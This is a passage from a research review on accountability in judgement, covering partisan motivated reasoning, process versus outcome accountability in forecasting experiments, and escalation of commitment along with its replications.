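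Other research doesn't settle whether the appeal to fairness or the need to justify one's opinion mattered. Mullinix (2017), in *Civic Duty and Political Preference Formation*, argues that a strong sense of civic duty makes people want accurate opinions and so weakens the influence of party. If he is right, an appeal to fairness might work on its own. But Bolsen and colleagues discuss a study in which Taber and Lodge asked participants to be even-handed so that they could explain an issue to other students, and partisan bias persisted. Bolsen and colleagues suspect that this failed because explaining an issue doesn't require people to justify their own opinion about it.

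Bolsen and colleagues also draw on an experiment by Lord and colleagues about whether the death penalty deters murder, described in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017). Some participants were told to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The instruction to be objective did little, but the question greatly reduced the bias. Bolsen and colleagues take this as a sign that people need to justify their opinions as well as try to be fair. But the question gave participants a way to check their own reasoning, which they could do in private without justifying their opinions.

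### When rational people disagree

Measuring bias by how much a party endorsement influences someone has a deeper problem. If you trust your party's judgement, its support for a complicated energy law is a sensible reason to like the law. If having to give reasons makes you ignore the endorsement, you might even form a worse opinion.

Researchers usually define rational learning by Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

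new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one councillor thinks there is an 80% chance that private firms provide better elder care than the council does, and another thinks the chance is 20%. An unfamiliar consultancy reports that private firms are better. Both think there is a 50% chance that the consultancy is always right and a 50% chance that it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

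If private firms are better, the chance of this report is 75%, which is 50% for a consultancy that is always right plus 25% for a lucky coin toss. If they aren't better, only an unlucky coin toss could produce the report, and the chance is 25%. The report is three times as likely if private firms are better, so both councillors should triple their odds. The first councillor's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, and the other's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. They still disagree by 49 percentage points, even though they saw the same evidence and reasoned correctly.

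They should also now disagree about how reliable the consultancy is. The first councillor should put the chance that it is always right at 62%, and the second should put it at 29%, because the less probable a councillor finds the report, the more reason there is to doubt its source. A colleague who heard the second councillor call the report unreliable might well accuse him of motivated reasoning, even though the councillor has only revised his earlier beliefs in line with the evidence.

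*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in a plausible model of how people form beliefs, anyone whose wishes affect their conclusions has a perfectly rational counterpart with different prior beliefs who would reach the same conclusions from any evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to a report therefore can't show whether either group is biased, however many such comparisons researchers collect. Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, thinks the usual replies to this criticism fail and that researchers need a better theory of why group loyalty would give people a motive to believe particular things.

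The Danish experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because the question about the suppliers had a right answer. A participant who was unsure of her arithmetic might still reasonably have relied on what she already believed about private firms. But the researchers randomly assigned the justification request, so a change in how much participants' views influenced their answers is evidence of the request's effect, whether or not those views reflected what people wished were true.

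### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided the problem by varying the order in which people learned things. The order shouldn't matter to a rational person, because tripling the odds and then doubling them gives the same result as doubling them first. But someone who learns early which conclusion she would like may pay less attention to the evidence against it, and so have less of that evidence to weigh later.

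The researchers first tested this with party loyalty. About 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans considered real proposals from state ballots, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could randomly choose which party seemed to support it without inventing endorsements. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the endorsements.

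Support was about 12 percentage points higher when the participant's own party seemed to back the proposal than when the other party did, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable reason instead of an unfavourable one. The endorsements had no more effect when they came first, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an extra effect of much more than 1 point. People therefore seem to have treated their party's position as information rather than engaged in motivated reasoning, at least on these proposals, which most of them probably didn't associate with either party. The result may not apply to abortion or immigration.

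Little and Nunnari then had another 1,500 people argue about some of the same proposals. They randomly chose whether each participant would write an argument for or against a proposal, and offered a bonus for being persuasive. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned their side after reading, people arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than people arguing against. Among those who learned it before reading, the difference was about 12 points. This is hard to explain as rational learning, since a randomly assigned side is not evidence of whether a proposal is any good.

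Perhaps half of the extra effect seems to have arisen while people were reading, when participants who knew they would argue in favour became more positive relative to those who knew they would argue against. Participants were also more likely to use information that suited their side if they had known their side when they read it. But the researchers hadn't planned these tests, and a planned test of whether people remembered convenient information better found no clear difference. Participants also may not have wanted to believe anything in particular. Someone preparing a case has a practical reason to look for useful material, and her opinion may just follow from what she notices.

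This experiment didn't test accountability directly, because participants didn't have to justify their own opinions and the bonus rewarded persuasion instead of accuracy. But it suggests an explanation for the Danish result, since the request in that study also told people to think about how they would persuade an opponent. Politicians who already have a side may search the figures for material they can use, much as these participants did with the information they read. Members of the public seemed to improve when given the same request, perhaps because fewer of them felt obliged to defend a side.

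This also adds a condition to the advice that the analyst's colleagues should warn her early about their questions. Asking her in March to prepare the case for the programme may bias how she reads the data.

Another way to avoid the measurement problem is to assign people a loyalty. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* They gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants were then more willing to accept statements that flattered their team, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, the teams should have had equal knowledge of the two countries. This is good evidence that even a trivial loyalty can affect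 what people call true, although some participants may just have been cheering for their side, since they had nothing to lose by doing so.

### What would settle the question

Research hasn't established whether having to give reasons makes partisan judgement more or less biased. The direct evidence on the public is one borderline result and one experiment that also asked people to be fair. The only direct evidence on politicians is one surprising result from one country. The recent experiments measure motivated reasoning better, but neither Little and Nunnari nor Hubeny and colleagues randomly assigned people to expect to justify their own views. Other new work tests different remedies. For example, *Could I Ever Lose Your Support?* (2026) reports three experiments in which information about social norms reduced partisans' willingness to support a leader unconditionally.

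A better test would randomly assign people to three groups. One group would expect to explain how they reached their answers to someone whose politics they didn't know, another would expect to persuade a political opponent, and the third would expect no conversation. Everyone would answer questions that have a right answer, and would also answer privately for a bonus that depended on accuracy, so that researchers could separate what people believe from what they are willing to defend. If the effect on the public is as big as Christensen and Moynihan estimated, comparing just two of these groups would require about 3,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly three times as many as in their analysis.

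## Is it better to answer for one's reasoning or for one's results?

Which is better seems to depend on how reliable the known methods are and how often results come in. In early laboratory experiments, people usually made better judgments when they had to answer for their reasoning. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament, much larger than any of those experiments, people who had to answer for their results were slightly more accurate.

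Suppose a forecaster tells her manager in January that a foreign government has a 75% chance of surviving the year, and it falls in October. Under outcome accountability, the manager judges her only on the result, so the forecast counts against her. Under process accountability, he judges her on how she reached the forecast. He might ask how often similar governments have fallen, and whether she revised her forecast when a coalition partner walked out in September. If her answers are good, she gets credit even though the government fell. A colleague who gave the government a 10% chance just because he disliked the prime minister would do well under outcome accountability and badly under process accountability. Many employers use a mixture of the two, which researchers call hybrid accountability.

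*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes spirited arguments about this choice in schools, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to hold people responsible for results they can't control, since this only rewards the lucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people under pressure may find ways to control results that had seemed uncontrollable. They also worry that employees judged on process will follow accepted procedures as a ritual and use them as an excuse when things go wrong.

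### The early case for process accountability

*What I do or how I do it* (2021), an article about accountability and willingness to try new methods, describes a well-known early comparison by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which participants chose jurors for a fictional trial. Those who had to justify their method made more use of the information about each candidate, which helped only when the information was relevant to the case. De Langhe's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, adds that their judgements were more consistent and better calibrated than those of participants judged on results. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things she is 70% sure of turn out to be true.

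Forecasts can be well calibrated without being very accurate. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. In one of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiments, process accountability improved calibration. In another, it improved discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that are true than to things that aren't. Process accountability didn't make judgements more accurate overall in either experiment.

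Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. He already wants to hit the ball, and the shout doesn't tell him how. It may also make him nervous, whereas someone judged on her method has less to fear as long as the method is defensible. In another experiment, by Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), participants judged managers' leadership potential from interviews. Those who were accountable for their method were more accurate, apparently because they paid closer attention and took more notes.

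Pressure for results can even lead people to abandon a method that works. De Langhe describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which participants saw a student's grades in three courses and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a rule that would be right 70% of the time: guess honours if at least two of the grades were As. Participants judged and rewarded for accuracy were more likely to depart from the rule and got fewer answers right. This mistake is easy to make because a rule that fails 30% of the time looks as if it could be improved, and each failure can look like a reason to make an exception.

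Patil and colleagues give two reasons why the early experiments may overstate the benefits of process accountability. First, participants usually didn't know what the evaluator considered a good method, whereas employees generally do and can follow the approved procedure even if it is a poor one. Second, participants judged on process typically expected an interview about their reasoning, while those judged on results often expected only a score or a bonus. An interview can make people feel that the researchers value what they think, so some of the apparent benefit of process accountability might come from being treated with more respect.

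### When there is no simple rule to find

In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga challenged the view that process accountability is always better. They suspected that it mainly encourages people to look for rules about how each piece of information affects the answer. If so, it should help only when such rules exist.

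In the first of three experiments, 131 students learned to predict how popular mobile phones were with elderly customers. The eight phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, with two versions of each feature. In each of 120 rounds, students saw a phone, predicted its popularity on a scale from 0 to 8, and then learned the correct figure. Some expected an interview about their strategy, and others knew that only their accuracy would count. All agreed to let the researchers share their evaluation scores with other participants and instructors.

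For about half of the students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity:

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Each letter is 1 if the phone has the more popular version of a feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers also added random variation. A student could do well by working out that, say, red adds three points and a tall shape adds two.

For the others, the researchers transformed this score:

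complex popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (simple popularity − 4)²

Whether a feature raises or lowers a phone's popularity now depends on the phone's other features. Feature c raises popularity from 1 to 4.3 if the phone has neither of the other two, but lowers it from 4.3 to 1 if the phone has both. Rules about single features are useless here, so students would do better to remember particular phones and how popular each one was.

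In the simple task, students who had to justify their strategy made smaller errors than students judged on accuracy. In the complex task, the two groups did about equally well. A second experiment with 87 students had the same pattern, and the advantage of process accountability in the simple task was fairly large (d of about 0.6). Students with low scores on a test of analytical reasoning gained the most from it. Those with high scores did equally well under either form of accountability, perhaps because they would have looked for rules anyway.

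The result for the complex task is weaker evidence than the result for the simple one because the students barely learned the complex task. In the first experiment, their typical error over the whole session was 2.35 points. Someone who always guessed the average popularity would have had an error of about 2.3 points, or somewhat more once the random variation is included. The students did improve with practice, but either form of accountability had little chance to help with a task this hard. The experiment doesn't show that outcome accountability is better for complex tasks, although Patil and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

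These experiments also compared two kinds of accountability without including a group that had neither. If people judged on process do better than people judged on results, process accountability may have helped or outcome accountability may have done harm.

Two later experiments compared people who had to justify their reasoning with people who did not. In the first, 144 people in Berlin estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as the length of their legs. The features multiplied each other's effects, so relying on memories of similar bugs made sense. Some participants had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgements, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. The researchers expected these participants to switch to looking for rules and become less accurate. But these participants were about as accurate as the others, and the researchers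 found no change in strategy when they modelled the judgements.

The second experiment, with 110 people in Basel, used an additive task like the simple one with the phones, where justification should have helped. Again it changed neither accuracy nor strategy. The data from participants' judgements of new bugs after the practice were about 11 times as probable if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. Having to justify their judgements did make people slightly less confident in them.

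The researchers suggest that outcome accountability may have caused the earlier difference by worsening people's judgement. This is plausible, but their experiments had no group with outcome accountability alone. Everyone also earned money for accurate answers, which is a mild form of outcome accountability, and occasional written justifications may create less pressure than an interview. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that asking for reasons reliably improves judgement, even on the kind of task that should suit it best.

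### A ten-month forecasting tournament

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and participants had only one session to learn. Forecasters of world events face a harder problem, because nobody knows how predictable the events are or which method is best. A forecasting tournament tested accountability under these conditions from August 2014 to June 2015. It was part of a competition sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

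The 1,850 forecasters were mostly American and highly educated. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could revise their probabilities until the answer was known. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. All first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability.

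Forecasters under process accountability received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. The researchers assured them that bad luck on a question could not lower their score. Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted, and people could use or ignore the course. Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

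The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across all the possible answers to a question:

Brier score = sum of (probability given to each answer − result for that answer)²

The result is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. Her score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

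Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get worse scores on average under this system. If an event has a 75% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 75% will average 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she says 100%, she will score 0 three times out of four and 2 the rest of the time, for a worse average of 0.5.

The table shows how accurate each group was, and how often someone who read an explanation from that group then changed their own forecast.

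| Form of accountability | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability led to significantly more accurate forecasts than process accountability, but the difference was small (d = 0.23). On a question with two answers, a Brier score of 0.28 instead of 0.33 is roughly like giving the right answer a 63% chance instead of 59%. These scores are for each group's average forecast, which cancels out some individual mistakes. For individual forecasters, the advantage of outcome accountability was only just significant by the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and result, and it disappeared when the researchers used the distance itself. Individuals under hybrid accountability were about as accurate as those under outcome accountability.

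Individual forecasters were about equally accurate on early questions whether they were accountable for process or outcome, but those accountable for outcome were more accurate on later ones. The gap between the groups' average forecasts also widened while a question was open, as new information came in. The researchers had expected process accountability to do better at first, because good guidelines protect beginners from obvious errors, and outcome accountability to overtake it later.

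According to the researchers, forecasters judged on results were freer to experiment and learn which strategies worked, while those judged on process stayed closer to the guidelines. However, in two surveys of employees and a laboratory experiment with 211 people, *What I do or how I do it* found that process accountability made people more willing to explore new ways of working, and outcome accountability made them less willing. The two findings may be compatible, because the tournament gave forecasters guidelines to follow, whereas people who have to justify their method when there is no accepted one must think of one themselves.

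Feedback could also explain the result. Forecasters judged on outcomes received an accuracy score about three times a month, whenever one of their questions closed, and could see how they ranked. Those judged on process learned how questions had turned out but got no detailed account of their accuracy until the end of the season. Forecasters who regularly see that they are overconfident can correct it, whatever they are judged on. To separate the effect of feedback from that of accountability, researchers would need to give everyone the same feedback on accuracy and vary only whether they were judged on process or outcomes.

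The test also favoured outcome accountability because it measured accuracy, which only the outcome and hybrid groups had to answer for. Forecasters under process accountability may have spent time writing good explanations instead of working on their predictions. They were also a little more likely to drop out. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

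The guidelines were probably of some use, because in every group the forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate. But rewarding people for using them may not make them more accurate. Careful forecasters may be more likely both to use guidelines and to be right, and a less careful person who starts citing guidelines to earn a better score won't necessarily become more careful.

Process accountability most clearly benefited the people who read others' explanations. Readers changed their forecasts nearly 30% more often after reading an explanation from the process group than after reading one from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the explanation came from. So 1,000 readings of explanations from the process group would produce about 90 better forecasts, compared with about 70 for the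 outcome group. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from each other might reasonably choose process accountability, despite slightly less accurate individual forecasts.

### Was any accountability better than none?

Forecasters who were accountable to nobody had an average Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for those accountable for their outcomes. This difference is much larger than any between the three forms of accountability, but it is harder to interpret.

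The researchers recruited the people for this comparison separately, through press coverage of earlier tournaments, and had them forecast on a different platform. They say they did not randomly assign people to the group without accountability, but they also describe randomly dividing the separate recruits between outcome accountability and no accountability. Both statements can be true if only the separate recruits could be assigned to no accountability. The scores fit this reading because they include a second outcome group, which also scored 0.28, alongside the group without accountability. If this reading is right, differences in recruitment can't explain the gap.

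Even then, the two groups differed in more than accountability. The accountable group had about 15 minutes of training, and the other group had none. This probably made little difference, since forecasters in the main experiment who were accountable for outcomes did equally well with and without training. A more serious problem is that the group without accountability received no feedback on its methods or results. The accountable group may have forecast better largely because it could see its scores, and showing people their scores privately might have had much of the same effect.

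The researchers also estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. This is a rough guess at best, because it combines a difference from the main experiment with one from the separate recruits. Nobody compared process accountability directly with no accountability.

### What happens when the experiments are combined

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including the tournament. Overall, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability than under process accountability, but the difference was not significant (the 95% interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability). Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments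 with complex tasks, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

The evidence for this rule is weak. Results varied widely between experiments, and a statistic called I² estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 96% overall, and still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so complexity leaves most of the variation unexplained. There were also only three simple tasks, so one unusual experiment could change their average a great deal.

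The classification is debatable too. Two doctoral students in nursing rated each task's complexity and judged thinking of ideas for a new product to be the simplest. They treated de Langhe and colleagues' study as a single complex task, although it was designed to compare a simple task with a complex one. The review also left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their article did not give the figures needed to calculate an effect.

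The review's list of experiments also contains errors. Sharon and colleagues give a total of 1,080 participants, but the sample sizes they list add up to 1,362. One experiment, a computer simulation of decision-making, is listed with groups of 207 and 215 people, the same numbers as the tournament. Somebody probably copied them by mistake, since the total would be right if the simulation had 140 participants. Another experiment is listed with all 80 participants in the outcome group and none in the process group, which would make a comparison impossible. The tournament numbers include only the forecasters who worked alone, and the two groups are apparently swapped.

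These may be errors in the list and not in the calculations. The interval for the overall result is about as wide as it would be for a single experiment with 1,080 people, which suggests that the researchers used the right total. It also suggests that the interval barely reflects how much the nine experiments disagreed, so the true uncertainty is considerably greater. It is plausible that complexity matters, but researchers still need to test this by randomly assigning both the form of accountability and the complexity of the task.

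### Luck, and what each form rewards

A forecaster judged on results can do everything right and still look incompetent. Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that intelligence agencies often have to predict events that may be unpredictable, and that politicians then blame them for the inevitable failures.

Luck matters less as the number of results grows. Suppose a series of unrelated events each have a 75% chance of happening. A skilled forecaster says 75% every time, and a lazy one always says 50%. The lazy forecaster gets the better Brier score 25% of the time on a single question, and the better average about 22% of the time over 10 questions, but less than 1% of the time over 100. Outcome accountability can therefore be fairly reliable for someone who makes dozens of forecasts a year, and very unreliable for an executive who makes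 one large investment. It is less reliable if the results are connected, as when a single recession ruins 20 forecasts.

The tournament was a favourable setting in this respect, because it had many questions, clear answers and frequent feedback. Where results are more random, accountability in general may not help. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

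Process accountability protects people from bad luck by giving them credit for a sound decision even when it fails. This should make them more willing to take a worthwhile risk or report an unpopular conclusion. But it also protects people who carefully follow a bad method. If an office requires three sources for every claim, an analyst can find three that all repeat the same rumour, and nobody will blame her when it proves false. If her manager never compares her conclusions with what happened, he might not discover the problem for years.

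Outcome accountability exposes methods that don't work and lets people use knowledge they find hard to put into words. But it also gives them reasons to choose easy questions and keep their best ideas to themselves. The tournament's researchers adjusted individual scores for the difficulty of the questions people chose, which an ordinary employer may not be able to do.

For the analyst with one report due in June, process accountability is probably the better choice, because a single result is weak evidence of her skill and her colleagues need to understand her reasoning. If she made a hundred forecasts a year, they could also score their accuracy. In the tournament, hybrid accountability produced explanations almost as persuasive as those from process accountability, with little or no loss of accuracy compared with outcome accountability. But the researchers tested only an equal split between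 process and outcome, so they can't say whether a different balance would have worked better.

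## Does a public commitment make it harder to change one's mind?

A public commitment probably does make it harder to change one's mind, although the evidence that people stick to their own choices is stronger than the evidence that an audience makes them do so. The wish for consistency that may help the analyst meet her deadline could also keep her attached to a mistaken belief or a failing plan. The resistance of Kiesler and Sakumura's participants and the defensive bolstering in Tetlock's 1989 experiment both suggest that commitment makes people hold firm, but neither result shows whether holding firm was a mistake.

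### Writing an answer down before others disagree

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students in New York which of three lines was as long as a fourth (*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*). The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials three other people all appeared to pick the same wrong line. In some sessions the three were accomplices sitting in the same room. In others, students sat behind partitions and saw the supposed answers as lights on a panel that the researchers controlled.

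Some students simply gave their answers. Others wrote down their own judgement before they learned what anyone else thought. Of these, some used a Magic Pad, a writing tablet that erases when the user lifts its plastic sheet, and wiped it after every trial. Others used an unsigned sheet of paper that they would throw away, or a signed sheet that they knew would go to the experimenter. These are the average numbers of errors, out of 24, in which students went along with the group:

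| How students recorded their first judgement | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students behind the partitions followed the group about 25% of the time if they wrote nothing and about 6% of the time if they signed a sheet. Writing on a pad that nobody else would read still reduced errors by a third. Students may have wanted to see themselves as consistent, or writing their answers down may have kept them from misremembering their first answers.

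The unsigned sheet worked at least as well as the signed one, so the difference between the pad and the signed sheet may not be an effect of publicity. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets felt as if others could see what they had written. Another possibility is that answers written on a sheet stayed visible, so a student could see each time she contradicted her earlier ones. With only 11 to 13 students in each of these groups, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

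Commitment protected these students from error because their first judgement was nearly always right and the group was wrong whenever it disagreed with them. No trial set a mistaken student against a correct group, but if writing an answer down makes people stick to it, they should also stick to a wrong answer when the group is right. Deutsch and Gerard concluded, more hopefully, that groups can use social pressure to help their members think for themselves. That seems fair where members start with good information. An analyst who records her forecast before a meeting will be less likely to give in to pressure, but she may also be less willing to change the forecast when her colleagues are right.

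### Putting more money into a failing choice

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the best-known study of escalation of commitment, or putting more into a failing plan because one chose it. He had 240 students at the University of Illinois play a financial executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra 10 million dollars. For the others, a different executive had already made that choice. All the students then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division either recovered or kept getting worse while the other did the opposite, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two.

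Students gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The usual explanation is self-justification. Cutting off the money would mean admitting that their first decision was wrong, and spending more gives that decision another chance to look right.

This result has not held up very well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 Americans recruited online. Participants gave the original division these average amounts, in millions of dollars:

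| How the original division had done | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Badly | 8.4 | 7.0 |

People gave more to a division they had chosen themselves (d = 0.41, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.60), close to Staw's 0.49. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, whereas Staw's students had given more. Having made the choice also did not appear to matter more after bad results. Even people who had picked the failing division gave it well under half of the new money. They seem to have favoured their own choice somewhat while responding fairly sensibly to the evidence.

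Part of that favouritism may come from prior beliefs rather than self-justification. Someone who chooses the consumer division presumably thinks it has better prospects, and may reasonably keep some of that confidence after five bad years. Many of the participants who took over from another executive would have chosen the other division. This difference in beliefs would produce the preference for one's own choice that Dhanda and colleagues found after both good and bad results.

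*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), another replication, found no escalation. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better. Staw's students had to write a short justification when they made their first choice, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it might have an effect of its own. That makes sense for a test of responsibility, but people who announce a plan usually have to defend it too, so the missing step may be the one that matters most for public commitments. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, also lists a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with mixed results.

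There is some evidence of how responsibility could distort judgement. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people who had started a failing project evaluated information about it in a biased way, which partly explained why they reinvested more. Such a person can read all the unfavourable reports and still dismiss them as unreliable.

The wider literature supports the escalation effect more strongly than these replications do. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies, which found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Spending is different from announcing a commitment, though, and people can escalate without telling anyone.

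### Does an audience make it worse?

In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), one of the few early experiments on this question, people played an administrator whose policy was failing. They put more money into the policy when their job was insecure and the board had been sceptical of it from the start. This is understandable, since dropping the policy would prove the board right and might get the administrator fired. If people in real jobs react the same way, a sceptical board may get less honesty about failure than a friendly one, even though its doubts were justified. But the participants couldn't really be fired, so the experiment may only show how people think an insecure manager would behave.

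A much larger experiment found no effect of being watched. In one of three experiments in *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 1,589 people decided what a company should do when it had nearly finished developing a product and a competitor launched a better one. Some knew that another participant would see their decision and could then send them more or less money, while others knew that their decision would stay private. The odds of persisting with the product were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95% interval 0.84 to 1.32). If half of the people persisted in private, this interval would correspond to between 46% and 57% persisting in public.

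The two results may be compatible. A stranger deciding whether to send a few cents is much less threatening than a hostile board. Dorison and colleagues also suggest that people may care about how others would judge them even when nobody is looking, in which case hiding the decision would change little. Their experiment varied whether other people could see the decision to continue, but participants had never promised anyone that the product would be finished. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because the experiment did not test the effect of a public commitment made before the bad news arrived.

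### Making it easier to stop

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people less attached to a losing project. People became less committed when the researchers made failure less threatening, set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, or held people accountable for how they made decisions instead of for the results. A manager judged on results may feel that she can protect herself only by making the project recover.

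The result about process accountability is now in doubt. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate it in 2021, keeping the materials and procedures as close as possible to the original. When their first experiment found no effect, they ran a second with more people and stronger accountability, and again found none. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists this as the only replication and records it as a failure. It tested only accountability, so no direct replication has tested the result about minimum targets.

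An experiment with repeated decisions complicates the picture. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek analysed data from 76 students who each played a manager mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students saw an inbox of five or six messages about the trainee, most of them unfavourable, such as one about an overdue report. They could read as many as they liked before deciding whether to keep him, dismiss him or transfer him. The researchers told one group that a committee had selected the trainee, and told the other two groups that they had selected him themselves. They also told one of these two groups that its members would have to explain the quality of their decision-making to a committee of experts.

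At each stage, the odds of keeping the trainee were less than half as high among people who thought a committee had selected him as among unaccountable people who thought they had selected him themselves. This helps with the problem in Staw's design because nobody in this experiment had really selected the trainee. The second group can't have picked the candidate they liked best and so started with a higher opinion of him, though they might still have assumed they had good reasons for choosing him.

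Moser and colleagues argue that process accountability takes time to work because an accountable manager needs evidence before she can justify dismissing a trainee. One bad message in his first month is weak grounds for dismissal. But she can only learn more about him by keeping him, and each time she decides to keep him, she adds a decision she may later want to defend. Gathering evidence can therefore give her a good reason to dismiss him while making her less willing to do it.

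Their data fit this account in some respects. Among people who expected to face the committee, the odds of favouring positive messages when choosing what to read were about a quarter as high. This benefit was concentrated in the first few stages, and people in all groups leaned more towards good news later. The effect on decisions seemed to come after the third stage.

However, the evidence that accountability changed the decisions is weak. The main tests either compared the unaccountable group that had "chosen" the trainee with the other two groups combined, or looked for a steady ordering across all three. Either test could give a positive result mostly because people were readier to drop a trainee whom someone else had selected. With about 25 people per group, a direct comparison of accountable and unaccountable choosers would have been unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. *The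 de-escalation of commitment* (Moser, Wolff and Kraft, 2013), an earlier study by a team that included two of the same researchers, found that people escalated less when they knew beforehand that they would answer to an unknown audience. Some results are therefore positive, but the failed replication is a good reason not to rely on process accountability alone to stop a bad project.

### When it is reasonable to persist

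Calling persistence a bias assumes that stopping would have been better. This is often unclear, because stopping can be expensive. Continuing is worthwhile on average if

p × V − C > −Q

where p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth, C is the cost still to come, and Q is the cost of quitting. Money already spent does not appear in the formula, because it is gone either way. Suppose that finishing a product would cost another 4 million dollars, with a 30% chance of earning 10 million. Finishing loses 1 million on average, so the firm should stop if stopping is free. If it would have to pay its suppliers 2 million to cancel their contracts, it should finish.

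People can easily confuse the losses that quitting a project would cause with those the project has already caused. Delaware Public Media quotes the escalation researcher Dustin Sleesman on California's high-speed railway, whose projected cost has reportedly more than tripled since voters approved it. He notes that people have already had to move and that thousands of construction workers have started work. The people who moved have mostly borne that loss already, and finishing the railway will not undo it. Laying off the workers would be a new loss, so it should count in the decision about whether to quit.

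Sticking with a worse option can also be worthwhile if it earns a reputation for reliability. Dorison and colleagues asked 429 people to judge a chief executive who had either finished the inferior product or abandoned it. Participants rated the executive who finished it as having more integrity and being more benevolent (both d of about 0.4), but only slightly more able. In another experiment, 602 people could send money to a stranger who had faced the same choice. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger could return some of it. People sent 60% of their money to someone who had persisted and 47% to someone who had not.

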